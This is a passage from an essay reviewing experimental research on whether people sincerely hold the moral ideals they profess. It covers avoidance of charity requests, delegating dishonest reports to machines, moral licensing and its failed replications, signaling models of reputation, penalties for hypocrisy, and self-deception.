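DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and to paid surveys in the same area. They estimated that refusing the hospital's collector to his face felt as bad as losing $3.75, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. These estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the raw comparisons do.

Concern for reputation explains the unopened doors well, but it explains the box less easily. In that group, 12% of households ticked it, even though this showed the collector, and possibly the neighbours, that they did not want to be asked. That would be an odd message to leave on the front door if they mainly wanted to be thought generous. These households seem to have minded saying no in person more than letting people know that they would rather not give.

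### Cheating through a machine

People can also avoid spelling out what they want done. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature). Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and ten sixes would earn 60. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them.

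In the first study, with 597 participants, the researchers varied how explicit the instructions had to be. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, and about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule telling the machine what to report for each number. About half were honest when they trained the machine by picking one of three sets of examples (honest, partly dishonest or always six). Only about 15% were honest when they just had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

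People who set the dial to profit could tell themselves that they had never asked for a lie. Those who chose among the sets of examples had a weaker version of the same excuse. They probably knew what they were choosing, because a separate group correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave. The 95% may overstate how honest people are in private. The researchers classified participants individually, so anyone who suspected that the researchers could see their rolls had a reason to be careful.

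The machine seems to matter less than the vagueness. In a later study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked for more of it from the machine. Many of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible reported honestly instead, although obeying would have paid them more.

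Köbis and colleagues also expected people to delegate more often when the instructions could be vague. Their second study let 801 participants decide whether to use the machine, and about half did so whichever kind of instruction it took. People took advantage of the vague dial when they had it, but having it did not make them more likely to delegate, whereas the dictators who paid a dollar to leave gave up money for their excuse.

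### Whether avoidance means insincerity

Dictators who share when the stranger will know about the game, but pay to keep him from knowing, do not seem to sincerely hold generosity as an ideal. The private game strengthens the case, because the stranger would not learn about the game either way, and hardly anyone paid to leave. When these dictators wrote down a gift, they seem to have been professing generosity to protect their reputation.

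The experiments with hidden payoffs are harder to interpret, because concern for other people's opinions cannot fully explain the results. Grossman and Hua note that people also avoid the information under double-blind conditions, in which even the experimenters cannot connect a choice with a person. If nobody else can find out, people must be hiding the consequences partly from themselves, and someone who did not care about fairness at all would have no need to. In tho Pesch and colleagues' study, people who were generous only when they saw the payoffs were more prone to guilt than the consistently selfish but less prone to it than the consistently generous, so they probably do hold the standard of fairness, though weakly.

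Feeling guilty about breaking a standard is different from wanting to live by it. If a pill let people refuse a beggar without discomfort, someone who only wanted to avoid feeling bad would gladly take it. Someone who wanted to be generous might also take it in a weak moment, but she would have reason to regret it afterwards, because the discomfort was helping her do what she wanted. Not clicking the button works rather like taking the pill, and one cannot tell from the choice alone which kind of person made it.

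People can also avoid things in order to keep to a standard. A recovering gambler who takes the long way home to avoid the casino is sincere about giving up gambling. This defence does not work well for people who leave the payoffs hidden, because they can already see the temptation, the extra dollar, on the screen. They are avoiding the reason to resist it, more like a gambler who will not open his bank statements. But Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some people avoided information about their own payoffs so that they could be generous without considering what it would cost them. They add that this kind of ignorance is rare and often vanishes when the framing or the incentives change slightly.

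The defence works better for people who avoid collectors. Suppose a woman has already decided how much to give each year and to which charities, and knows she finds it hard to refuse anyone in person. If she opens the door, she may give $10 to a cause she thinks less important. That gift would be weak-willed, and not answering the door would be consistent with her ideal of generosity. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that the households that gave them nothing probably gave to other charities.

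Some people may also sincerely hold a narrower standard than the one they seem to profess. The dictators who left quietly may really want not to disappoint anyone, and they avoided it by making sure the stranger expected nothing. Similarly, a man who would never report a false six himself, but who turns the dial to profit, may be sincere about not telling lies. He would probably call this standard honesty, even though it allows him to have a machine make false reports for him.

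## Whether good deeds license bad ones

A man who spends Saturday morning clearing litter from a park may feel freer to be rude to the waiter at lunch. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the claimed effect that a good deed makes a person more likely to behave badly afterwards. If the effect is real, it seems to show that the man wanted to be thought considerate, by others or by himself, rather than to be considerate. He might well relax once he had done enough to earn that opinion, but clearing litter would give him no reason to stop if he wanted to be considerate.

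### Credits and credentials

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. On the credits account, good deeds work like deposits in a bank. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* explains that people still see the later act as wrong, but offset it with the earlier good one. On the credentials account, the good deed changes how people interpret the later act, so they see no wrong to offset. For example, a manager who has just hired a Black applicant and then prefers a White one for the next job can tell himself that race had nothing to do with his preference.

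*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each account predicts. Credentials should help only when the later act could be seen as innocent and is of the same kind as the earlier one. A record of hiring women, for example, does not excuse stealing. Credits should also work between different kinds of act, but they should fail when the later act is plainly wrong and contradicts the earlier one, because the person then looks like a hypocrite.

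Either mechanism could affect how a person sees himself or how other people see him. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) argue that good deeds make people secure in their moral self-regard, which would let them relax their standards even in private. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reports that other people become more lenient too, condemning a hit-and-run or an affair less if they know that the offender has done something good, such as helping the homeless. A person who cared only about reputation would therefore have reason to relax his standards after a good deed, but only if somebody had seen it.

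### The original experiments

Monin and Miller published the first well-known demonstration in 2001. In one of their studies, as Chambers (2023) describes it in *Revisiting moral licensing*, participants who first had the chance to recommend a Black woman for a hypothetical job were then more willing than other participants to prefer a White man for a second job. In another study, people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements expressed more discriminatory attitudes in a later hiring task.

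The credentials account takes its name from these results, but they do not test it directly. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed a later replication for Chambers, objected that the experiment measured only people's willingness to state a preference, not whether a good record made the preference look less prejudiced to them.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) told participants that the research was about handwriting and asked them to copy nine words, then use those words in a short story about themselves. The words named good traits, bad traits or neutral things such as books and keys. Participants could then pledge a small donation to charity. In another of the studies, participants instead imagined managing a factory and decided how much of the time to run a costly pollution filter. People who had written about their good traits gave less and chose to run the filter less.

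Each group contained only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated that the good-trait groups differed from the neutral groups by 0.62 and 0.59 standard deviations. These differences are sizeable, but both confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 1.3, so the true effects could have been anywhere from zero to very large.

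Blanken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 105 Dutch students, 150 more Dutch students and 940 Americans online. They found no licensing in any of the three studies. Around half of the participants had not followed the writing instructions (some wrote about somebody else, for instance), but the student studies showed no more licensing among those who had. Pooling the new studies with the original ones gave an effect of 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

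### How the estimates shrank

A year later, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. This means that the average person who had done, recalled or imagined a good deed then behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group.

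But the average study had only about 80 participants, and effects tended to be larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. If journals mostly accept significant results, the small studies that get published will be the ones that happened to find large effects. Averaging them overestimates the effect, however many there are.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this bias using the data from another meta-analysis, which had reported an average effect of d = 0.32. They first fixed some errors. The data listed one experiment on green shopping with an effect above 3, because the original paper had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. The correct value was about 0.5. After they fixed the errors and merged results from the same participants, the average was 0.27.

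Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for publication bias. The first, PET-PEESE, fits a line through the studies' effects and standard errors to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05, or no licensing. The second, a selection model, estimates how likely nonsignificant results are to be published and adjusts for the missing ones. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure could be too low and the second too high, so the data are compatible with a small effect or none.

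Ferguson and colleagues found that earlier reviewers had included only experiments whose authors predicted licensing and had left out similar ones whose authors expected people to go on behaving well, a pattern psychologists call moral consistency. Many of the omitted experiments test the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request and then a larger one. In one example from 1979, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

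Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds of experiment, with 217 effects from 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only when the later act was bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25, where g is d adjusted for small samples). When the later act was good, such as giving to charity, the average was −0.07, a slight tendency towards consistency. Consistency was much stronger in the foot-in-the-door studies, at 0.44.

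This does not fit either mechanism well. People usually judge a failure to do good less harshly than an outright wrong, and such a failure is easier to explain away. Both accounts therefore predict licensing when people are deciding whether to do something good, but Ferguson and colleagues did not find it there. A further problem for the credentials account is that they found licensing between different kinds of act but not between acts of the same kind, although the same-kind group included many foot-in-the-door studies, which would have hidden any licensing.

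Doing something bad after a good deed is also better evidence about whether people sincerely hold their professed ideals than declining to do more good. A woman who gives to one charity and turns down the next may have given as much as she thinks she should. But giving to charity is no reason to cheat, so someone who cheats because she has just given seems to be using her good deed as an excuse. Still, some of the bad acts in these experiments were mild or ambiguous, such as preferring a White candidate for an imaginary job.

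### Running the studies again

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016), a large collaboration between laboratories, repeated Monin and Miller's study. Kuper and Bott report that the effect appeared among 3,134 participants, but at d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hiring study online with 932 Americans and found no consistent effect. The effect was close to zero when the job scenario concerned race, and it reversed when the scenario concerned gender. People who had been able to choose a woman were then less inclined to favour men (d between −0.38 and −0.50).

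In a review published alongside Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Štěpán Bahník suggests that participants 20 years ago may have felt they were choosing the outstanding applicant despite her race or sex, whereas participants now may feel they are choosing her because of it. If so, choosing her is no longer such good proof that they are unprejudiced. But Giurge, Lin and Effron, in *No Evidence that Endorsing Female Candidates Licenses People to Favor Men*, tested a contemporary choice, endorsing a female presidential candidate in 2020–21, and did not find licensing either. Effron had helped run the earlier study in which endorsing Obama seemed to license people to favour Whites, so he is unlikely to have been trying to discredit the idea.

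Researchers who repeat famous results may choose the doubtful ones. A team at Berkeley avoided this by picking studies at random. *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides from October 2024 by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes how they narrowed 224 articles to about 110 suitable studies in 53 papers. Each of 22 doctoral students then re-ran one study online, with two and a half times the original sample and a plan registered in advance. The team dropped one study because the meaning of its materials had changed over time. Some of the others tested two effects, so there were 25 findings in all.

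| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two of the 25 tests, and one of those two results was only marginally significant. Even if licensing did not exist, 25 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result in its favour nearly half the time. Chance is a much worse explanation for the five consistency findings, since it would produce five or more in fewer than one in a thousand such audits. All five concerned charitable giving or the environment, while the two licensing findings concerned dishonest or immoral acts. This roughly matches the division Ferguson and colleagues found, though two findings are too few to add much support.

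The audit does not appear to have since been published as a paper or preprint, so other researchers have had little chance to check the details. It also covers only experiments that can be run online, which may matter a great deal.

### Who is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) think that licensing is real but depends on having an audience. For *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, they gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and, where they could, sorted the results by how closely participants were observed. People who were alone or online counted as unobserved, those in a shared laboratory or classroom as partly observed, and those who answered directly to an experimenter or got feedback on their answers as explicitly observed. The corrected figures in the table allow for publication bias.

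| Observation | Effects | Participants | Licensing (g) | Corrected g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

In the paper's main calculation, the results from explicitly observed people were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not. The results from unobserved people were about nine times as likely if licensing does not exist, although another passage in the paper gives a figure closer to three times.

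This could explain the Berkeley audit. Its participants answered online, unobserved, so on Rotella and colleagues' account a good deed would not have protected their reputation or given them a reason to relax afterward. Rotella and colleagues suggest that psychologists stopped detecting a real social effect when they moved their experiments from laboratories to the internet.

Selective publication is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern, however. Donnelly and colleagues calculate that the typical original study had only a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11% chance of detecting one as small as the replication found. Yet 73% of the original findings showed licensing. Selective publication can produce that many positive results even if observation has no effect. It would also explain why Blanken and colleagues' two student replications failed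 even though they took place in a laboratory. Observation is needed mainly to explain the 11 results in the bottom row of the table.

Those 11 results come from about 50 people each, while the unobserved ones come from about 220 each. Small studies like these 11 have misled this field before. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of publication bias among them, but bias is hard to detect in so few studies. The corrected estimate of 0.51 has an interval from zero to 0.79, and one of six checks with different starting assumptions gave no support for an effect.

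The middle row also fits the theory poorly. People in a classroom or shared laboratory should feel somewhat watched, and their results fall between the other two rows before correction, but the effect disappears afterwards. Perhaps only direct contact with an observer is enough to produce the effect, or perhaps publication bias produced the earlier pattern.

Observed and unobserved experiments also differ in other ways. Someone who answers to an experimenter in person may pay more attention, take the good deed more seriously or find the situation more real than someone clicking through a survey at home. Rotella and colleagues report that the difference remains when they allow for study location, publication status and the type of good deed. But they had too few studies to test combinations of these features, and they did not rate the studies' quality. They also found licensing among people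 who were in a laboratory but unobserved (g = 0.25, before any correction for publication bias), and none among unobserved people online. They take this as a sign that social cues matter even when nobody is looking. It could equally mean that something else about laboratories matters, or that people in them were thinking about their self-image.

The best way to separate these possibilities is to give people the same tasks and vary only the audience. Ferguson and colleagues summarize the few studies that have tried this, which have conflicting results. Monin and Miller found licensing whether the two acts had the same audience or different ones, which counts against the reputation explanation, although Rotella and colleagues consider that study too small to be conclusive. Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found licensing only when both acts were public, and consistency when the first act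 was private. Greene and Low (2014) found licensing only when the later act was private. The Berkeley team's marginal licensing finding came from re-running a study by Greene and Low.

### What a licence would reveal

If Rotella and colleagues are right, people who behave less well after a good deed are managing their reputations. They suggest that it takes less to keep a good reputation than to earn one, so a person who has just looked generous can be slightly less generous without losing much esteem. They do not think people need to do this deliberately.

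Even so, this would not show that the person holds the ideal only for the sake of reputation. Suppose a man gives $10 to charity when his colleagues are watching, $6 when they are watching but have just seen him volunteer, and $6 when he is alone. Volunteering reduces his donation by the $4 he would have given to impress his colleagues. The other $6 may come from a sincere ideal of generosity. Licensing experiments compare the first two amounts. To judge his sincerity, one would need to know how much he gives when alone, and why.

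Most participants in these experiments, more than 15,000 people, were unobserved, and they showed little or no sign of treating a good deed as permission to behave badly. This doesn't show that they sincerely hold their ideals, because someone with no ideals would also behave the same way after a good deed as before it. But it removes what had looked like a general reason to doubt their sincerity. Compared with the coin flips and hidden payoffs, where many people did take the excuse on offer, licensing is poor evidence that professed ideals are insincere.

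The consistency findings are slightly more encouraging. The Berkeley participants who did more for charity or the environment after a real or imagined first good act had no audience except the researchers. In an earlier experiment by Rotella and Barclay (2020), people who recalled a good deed also gave more than people who recalled something neutral. Thinking about a good deed may have reminded them of an ideal they hold.

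Self-perception theory, which Ferguson and colleagues discuss, is another explanation. People infer what they are like partly from what they have done, and then try to act consistently with that view of themselves. A man who remembers helping a neighbour may conclude that he is a helpful person and give to charity because that is what helpful people do. His donation would look the same whether he cared about helping or mainly wanted to keep thinking well of himself.

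## Signaling theories of why people profess ideals

People cannot directly see how much others care about honesty or generosity, so they judge one another by words and actions. This gives everyone a reason to speak and act in ways that suggest good character. Social scientists call such behavior signaling. A large donation works as a signal because someone who cared less about the cause would be less willing to part with the money. But professing an ideal requires almost no sacrifice. A miser can say "I wish I gave more" as easily as a generous person can, so it is puzzling that anyone gains esteem by saying it.

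### When cheap words carry information

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are free to make and don't bind the speaker. Cheap talk is informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Two friends who have agreed to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about which café they are in. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 model that some information gets through even when interests only partly match, though the message becomes vaguer as interests diverge.

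Generous people and misers both want others to think they are generous. If professing an ideal takes no sacrifice and nobody ever checks whether people live up to it, both will say the same thing, and listeners will learn nothing about who is generous.

In practice, people usually have some reason not to profess ideals they don't hold. A miser, for example, may dislike lying. People who hear him praise generosity may ask him for money, or notice later that he never gives any and think worse of him than if he had kept quiet. He therefore has more reason than a generous man to avoid the claim, and a claim is more informative the more it deters people it doesn't fit compared with people it does.

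How much a listener learns from a statement also depends on how many people make it. When nearly everyone claims to value honesty, a listener learns very little from the claim, but someone who declined to make it would stand out. People may then profess the ideal simply to avoid looking worse than everyone else.

### A model of giving and being seen

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Bénabou and Tirole model people as having three motives for a good deed. They may value it for its own sake, want a reward for it, or want the reputation it brings. Observers see only the deed, so they have to guess how much each motive contributed.

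In a simplified version without rewards, a person gives if

v + x · m · (E[v | gives] − E[v | refuses]) > c

Here v is the value she places on giving for its own sake, c is what giving costs her, and m is how much she cares about being thought generous. The visibility of her choice is x, which covers how likely others are to see it, how many will hear of it and how long they will remember it. E[v | gives] is the average v among people who give, which is an observer's best guess of v for anyone who gives. The term in brackets is therefore the difference giving makes to what observers think of her.

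Suppose that people's values of v are spread evenly from $0 to $10 and that giving costs $8. Anna's v is $6. If nobody can see her choice, x is zero and she doesn't give, because $6 is less than $8. When choices are unseen, only the 20% of people whose v is above $8 give.

Suppose the choice is public, and x times m is 0.6 for everybody. With an even spread, the bracket is always $5. For example, if everyone above $5 gives, the givers average $7.50 and the refusers $2.50. Being seen to give is therefore worth 0.6 × $5 = $3. Anna's total rises to $9, so she gives, and so does everyone else whose v is above $5.

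An observer who knows all this except Anna's v could draw the following conclusions. The private acts are those the observer discovers by accident.

| Act | Who does it | Average v |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in public | Everyone above $5 | $7.50 |
| Refuses in public | Everyone below $5 | $2.50 |
| Gives in private | Everyone above $8 | $9.00 |
| Refuses in private | Everyone below $8 | $4.00 |

A public gift is good evidence that the giver is more generous than average. But only two in five of the public givers would have given unseen, and an observer cannot tell which ones. A private gift is more impressive because the giver expected no esteem for it. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's remark that people tend to admire anonymous donations most, although these typically make up less than 1% of all donations.

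Anna refuses to give in private, as do people who place no value on giving, yet she would happily give in private if it cost $5. Many of the experiments described earlier offered people one private choice at one price. Someone who fails such a test may sincerely hold the ideal but value it too little to act on it at that price. The model also leaves out weakness of will. It treats whatever moves Anna to act as what she values, so if she sincerely wanted to give but lacked self-control, she would look like someone with a low v.

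In this example everyone cares equally about esteem. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people differ in how much they care, publicity makes good deeds harder to interpret. Half of the population might ignore their image, while the other half want esteem badly enough to give in public however little they value giving. Out of 100 people, 60 would then give: the 50 who want esteem and ten of the others. The givers' average v would be $5.67 and the refusers' $4.00. The difference would shrink from $5 to $1.67, so although more people would give, observers would learn much less about a giver from the gift.

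### Evidence that visibility and rewards matter

When Switzerland introduced voting by post, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Patricia Funk, who found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes. If people had voted only out of duty, making it easier should have increased turnout everywhere. The fall in small communes, where people are most likely to notice an absence, suggests that some residents had been voting so that others would see them do it.

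The model also implies that paying people for a good deed can make them less willing to do it, because observers may suspect they did it for the money. Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. As Bénabou and Tirole report, 52% of women agreed when there was no payment, but only 30% did when the researchers offered about $7. When participants could pass the $7 on to a cancer charity, 53% of women agreed. The share of men who agreed changed much less (28%, 37% and 33%).

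Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference by supposing that women have more to gain from looking compassionate, to others or to themselves. That fits the figures, but they did not measure it. The percentages are also imprecise, because dividing the sample by three conditions and two sexes left only about 40 people in each group. Even so, if women had been put off simply by being offered payment, the option of giving it away should not have brought the figure back to 53%.

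### When the observer is oneself

Reputation alone cannot explain why people avoid information in experiments where nobody could identify them. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people also signal to themselves. Someone asked to donate money will probably remember next year whether she gave, but she may not remember exactly how much she cared or how tempted she was to keep the money. She will then have to judge herself by what she did, as self-perception theory describes.

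The same equation covers this case. The observer is now Anna's later self, x measures how likely she is to forget her motives, and m is how much she cares about thinking well of herself. If x times m is again 0.6, giving again adds $3 to her reasons because it improves the observer's guess about her. So she gives even though nobody else will know, and later concludes that her v must be at least $5.

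This explains why ignorance can serve as an excuse even in private. A woman who takes the extra dollar without looking at the other person's payoff will remember a choice that, as far as she knew, could have been harmless. Bénabou and Tirole cite an early version of that experiment as evidence that people care about their self-image.

In an anonymous survey, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson asked about 1,300 people which features of a car mattered most to them. Environmental performance came near the top and social status near the bottom. When respondents were asked what really mattered to their neighbours or to average compatriots, the order was reversed. If the sample was typical, the two sets of answers cannot both be right, because the respondents are also other people's neighbours. Car dealers gave answers in between, so respondents were perhaps too generous about their own motives and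 too harsh about everyone else's.

Self-signaling also means that a man who donates anonymously may be doing so to think well of himself. A possible test is whether he would still want to donate if he knew he would forget the gift by the next morning. Forgetting would make no difference if he only wants the money to reach the poor, but it would defeat his purpose if he wants to look back on his generosity.

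### Condemning other people

People often profess an ideal by criticising someone who falls short of it. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that such criticism is a signal, and that people dislike hypocrites for sending it falsely. Other possible explanations are that hypocrites seem weak, or inconsistent, or worse than other wrongdoers because they know better.

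The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies in which the researchers tested their explanation. In Study 1, 619 people read four stories about doping in athletics, cheating in an exam, missing a team deadline and infidelity. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. They evidently treated the condemnation as a clue to behaviour and ignored it once they had better information. In Study 2, condemning a practice improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it.

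Study 3 compared hypocrites with liars. In one story, Becky hears that an acquaintance downloads music illegally. She either says this is wrong, says she doesn't do it herself, or makes no comment, and shortly afterwards she downloads music illegally. Participants read four stories like this and rated the characters on qualities such as trustworthiness. The hypocrites averaged 32, the liars 36 and those who made no comment 45, with higher ratings being better.

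The difference between the hypocrites and the silent wrongdoers is large. The four-point difference between hypocrites and liars is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. In a later repeat of the study with 338 people, that difference was only 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance, though both groups again did clearly worse than the silent wrongdoers. People probably dislike hypocrites about as much as liars, which is striking because Becky, the hypocrite, never claimed to obey the rule.

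In Study 4, the researchers added what they call honest hypocrites, who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never criticised anyone. If participants disliked hypocrites for being weak or inconsistent, this admission should not have helped. In Study 5, hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious wrong did not benefit, so participants were not just rewarding candour.

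These judgments were about fictional characters, and often about small offences. In *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude from the wider research that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers.

Where the penalty exists, it helps explain how words that are easy to say can still be evidence of honesty. Suppose that someone gains three units of esteem by condemning cheats but loses ten if later exposed as one. An honest person can collect the three units safely, while a cheat can expect a net gain only if the chance of exposure is below 30%. Condemnation is therefore a more reliable sign of honesty when cheats are caught more often.

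Someone who says "I wish I gave more" largely escapes this check. Like the honest hypocrite, he endorses a standard and admits to falling short of it, so his friends learn nothing embarrassing when they find out that he gives very little. But they cannot find out whether he has the wish. If he doesn't, he is sending a false signal about his wishes rather than his conduct, which the check does not detect.

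A person could avoid any risk of hypocrisy by professing a lower standard, but others seem to penalise this more than hypocrisy. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, faced greater social penalties than people who condemned all lying and lied anyway. Combined with the results on honest hypocrites, this suggests that people forgive those who fail to meet an ideal more readily than those who give it up. If so, someone who does not intend to live by an ideal would still do best to profess it and apologise for his failures.

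It is less clear whether people who condemn others behave better themselves. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan describe an argument by the sociologists Willer, Kuwabara and Macy that audiences see people who enforce a norm as more sincere than people who don't, even though the enforcers are more likely to have broken it in private. On this view, people with something to hide have the most to gain from criticising others.

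*Being good to look good* reports contrary evidence. In one of its experiments, participants chose between a selfish and a fair option and also judged other people's choices. Those who described morality as more central to who they were judged selfishness more harshly and behaved more fairly themselves, so their condemnation was a partly honest signal. But they were harsher mainly towards others, not themselves, especially if they cared about status. Some of these people evidently cared about both fairness and looking fair, which makes it hard to separate those who sincerely value fairness from those who want to appear fair.

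### Believing one's own claims

A person who professes an ideal he knows he doesn't hold may give himself away. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. Someone who believes his own claim shows none of the signs of conscious lying. He also doesn't have to keep two versions of the facts in mind, and if others discover the falsehood, they may punish him less severely than if he had lied knowingly.

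Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested part of this theory in *Deception and Self-Deception*. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in anonymous groups of four. They told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing others in the study, face to face, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded accuracy.

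Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. Those who did not expect to persuade anyone averaged 57.8%, and those who did averaged 62.0%. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if one very pessimistic participant is left out. But in a follow-up with 400 people, the gap was larger, at 54.4% against 60.8%. Participants seem to have believed their estimates, since nobody else would see them and inflating them could only lose the participants money.

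The researchers then tested whether the extra confidence was useful. They gave the persuaders a hint about their results that was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the listeners' estimate by about a third of a point, although the persuaders spoke only one sentence. Part of this effect came from the numbers they stated, and part seems to have come from how they said them.

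If self-deception evolved to defeat lie detection, confidence should help most against listeners who are good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by giving some listeners a short lesson in lie detection. But in those sessions the random hints happened to match most people's true results, so the data are hard to interpret and their experiment leaves this part of the theory largely untested.

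Other studies support the main result. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their performance when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could learn how they had done, they looked for information in a way that made good news more likely. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that experienced debaters at international competitions came to believe the side they had been randomly assigned to argue. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after debaters heard the opposing case for an hour and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

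Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, objects that nobody can make himself believe something while knowing that it is false. He accepts that people gather and interpret information selectively, but calls this self-bias. The objection matters less than it seems, because a man who remembers his few donations and never adds them up can come to believe that he is generous without ever knowing that he isn't.

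A larger limitation is that these experiments concern test scores and debating motions, not moral ideals. They do not show that people who need to look generous come to believe they want to be generous, though that seems plausible. The shifts in the intelligence-test experiments were also only about four to six percentage points. Needing to persuade others made already overconfident people somewhat more so, which is a much smaller change than coming to sincerely hold a new ideal.

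### How much of it is for show

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that people routinely hide their selfish motives from themselves so that they can act on them while professing better ones. They apply this to charity, medicine, education, politics and religion, usually by comparing what people do with what their stated motives would require. If donors mainly wanted to help, for instance, they would try to find out which charities help most. Many never check, which makes more sense if they mainly want to look and feel kind.

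This is a reasonable way to generate suspicions, but it cannot show that image is the main motive, because people also fail to research their own pensions and medical treatment, where they plainly care about the outcome. Some of the evidence about publicity is ambiguous too. Fewer than 1% of donations may be anonymous, but a woman who sends a cheque in her own name and tells nobody is not advertising her generosity.

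The main philosophical reply is that an evolved function is different from a person's motive. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a mother sitting up with a feverish child is thinking about the child. Concern for fairness could likewise have evolved because fair people attracted allies, and the people who inherited it could still care about fairness for its own sake. Bénabou and Tirole's v is compatible with this, because it measures how much someone values a good deed apart from esteem, regardless of how they came to value it.

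The reply that reputation is only the evolutionary function of an ideal is stronger for some ideals than for others. A mother still cares for her child when nobody is looking. But if a man's concern for fairness disappears whenever he is unobserved, reputation seems to maintain that concern now, as well as explaining why it evolved. The dictator-game players who paid to leave are therefore a more worrying case than the people who lost a private coin flip and honoured the result.

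The theory doesn't imply that people who signal generosity lack it. In the example of Anna, the public givers cared three times as much about giving as the public refusers did. If public givers didn't care more, observers would have no reason to admire them. Reputational ideals depend on sincere ones, because if nobody who professed generosity were generous, professing it would soon stop impressing anyone.

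### The quarrel over virtue signaling

In everyday speech, virtue signaling is an insult aimed at people who express moral views to look good. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke give a more careful version of the complaint. They define moral grandstanding as contributing to public moral discussion in order to make others think well of one's moral character. A grandstander may believe everything he says, so he need not be a hypocrite. Tosi and Warmke worry that when many people grandstand, each has a reason to join in criticism that others have already made, to sound more outraged than the last speaker and to take a more extreme position. Listeners may then become cynical about moral talk in general.

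In *Virtue signalling is virtuous*, Neil Levy defends some of the behaviour that Tosi and Warmke criticise. He argues that people who repeat a moral objection still give others information. A listener may suspect that one person's objection to a practice is eccentric, but has better reason to think something is wrong when fifty people object, much as a patient should take a diagnosis more seriously after several doctors have reached it. Strong feeling can also be evidence, since it shows how confident the speaker is.

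The comparison with doctors holds only if the opinions are at least partly independent. Fifty doctors who have all read the first doctor's notes, and who would lose patients by disagreeing, add little to the first diagnosis. If people would join in a condemnation whatever they privately thought, the fiftieth condemnation is almost no evidence about whether the practice is wrong. Levy's argument is therefore stronger when more of the speakers would have stayed silent if they had disagreed.

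Whether onlookers believe a moral claim probably also depends on the setting. *Morality in the anthropocene* notes that shaming a stranger online rarely has any downside for the critic and often earns likes and shares. When thousands of people reprimand the same person, onlookers are less likely to think the outrage is genuine. This is roughly what Tosi and Warmke feared and what the theory of cheap talk would predict. The paper accepts that people can express real moral beliefs online, but others can easily discount them there.

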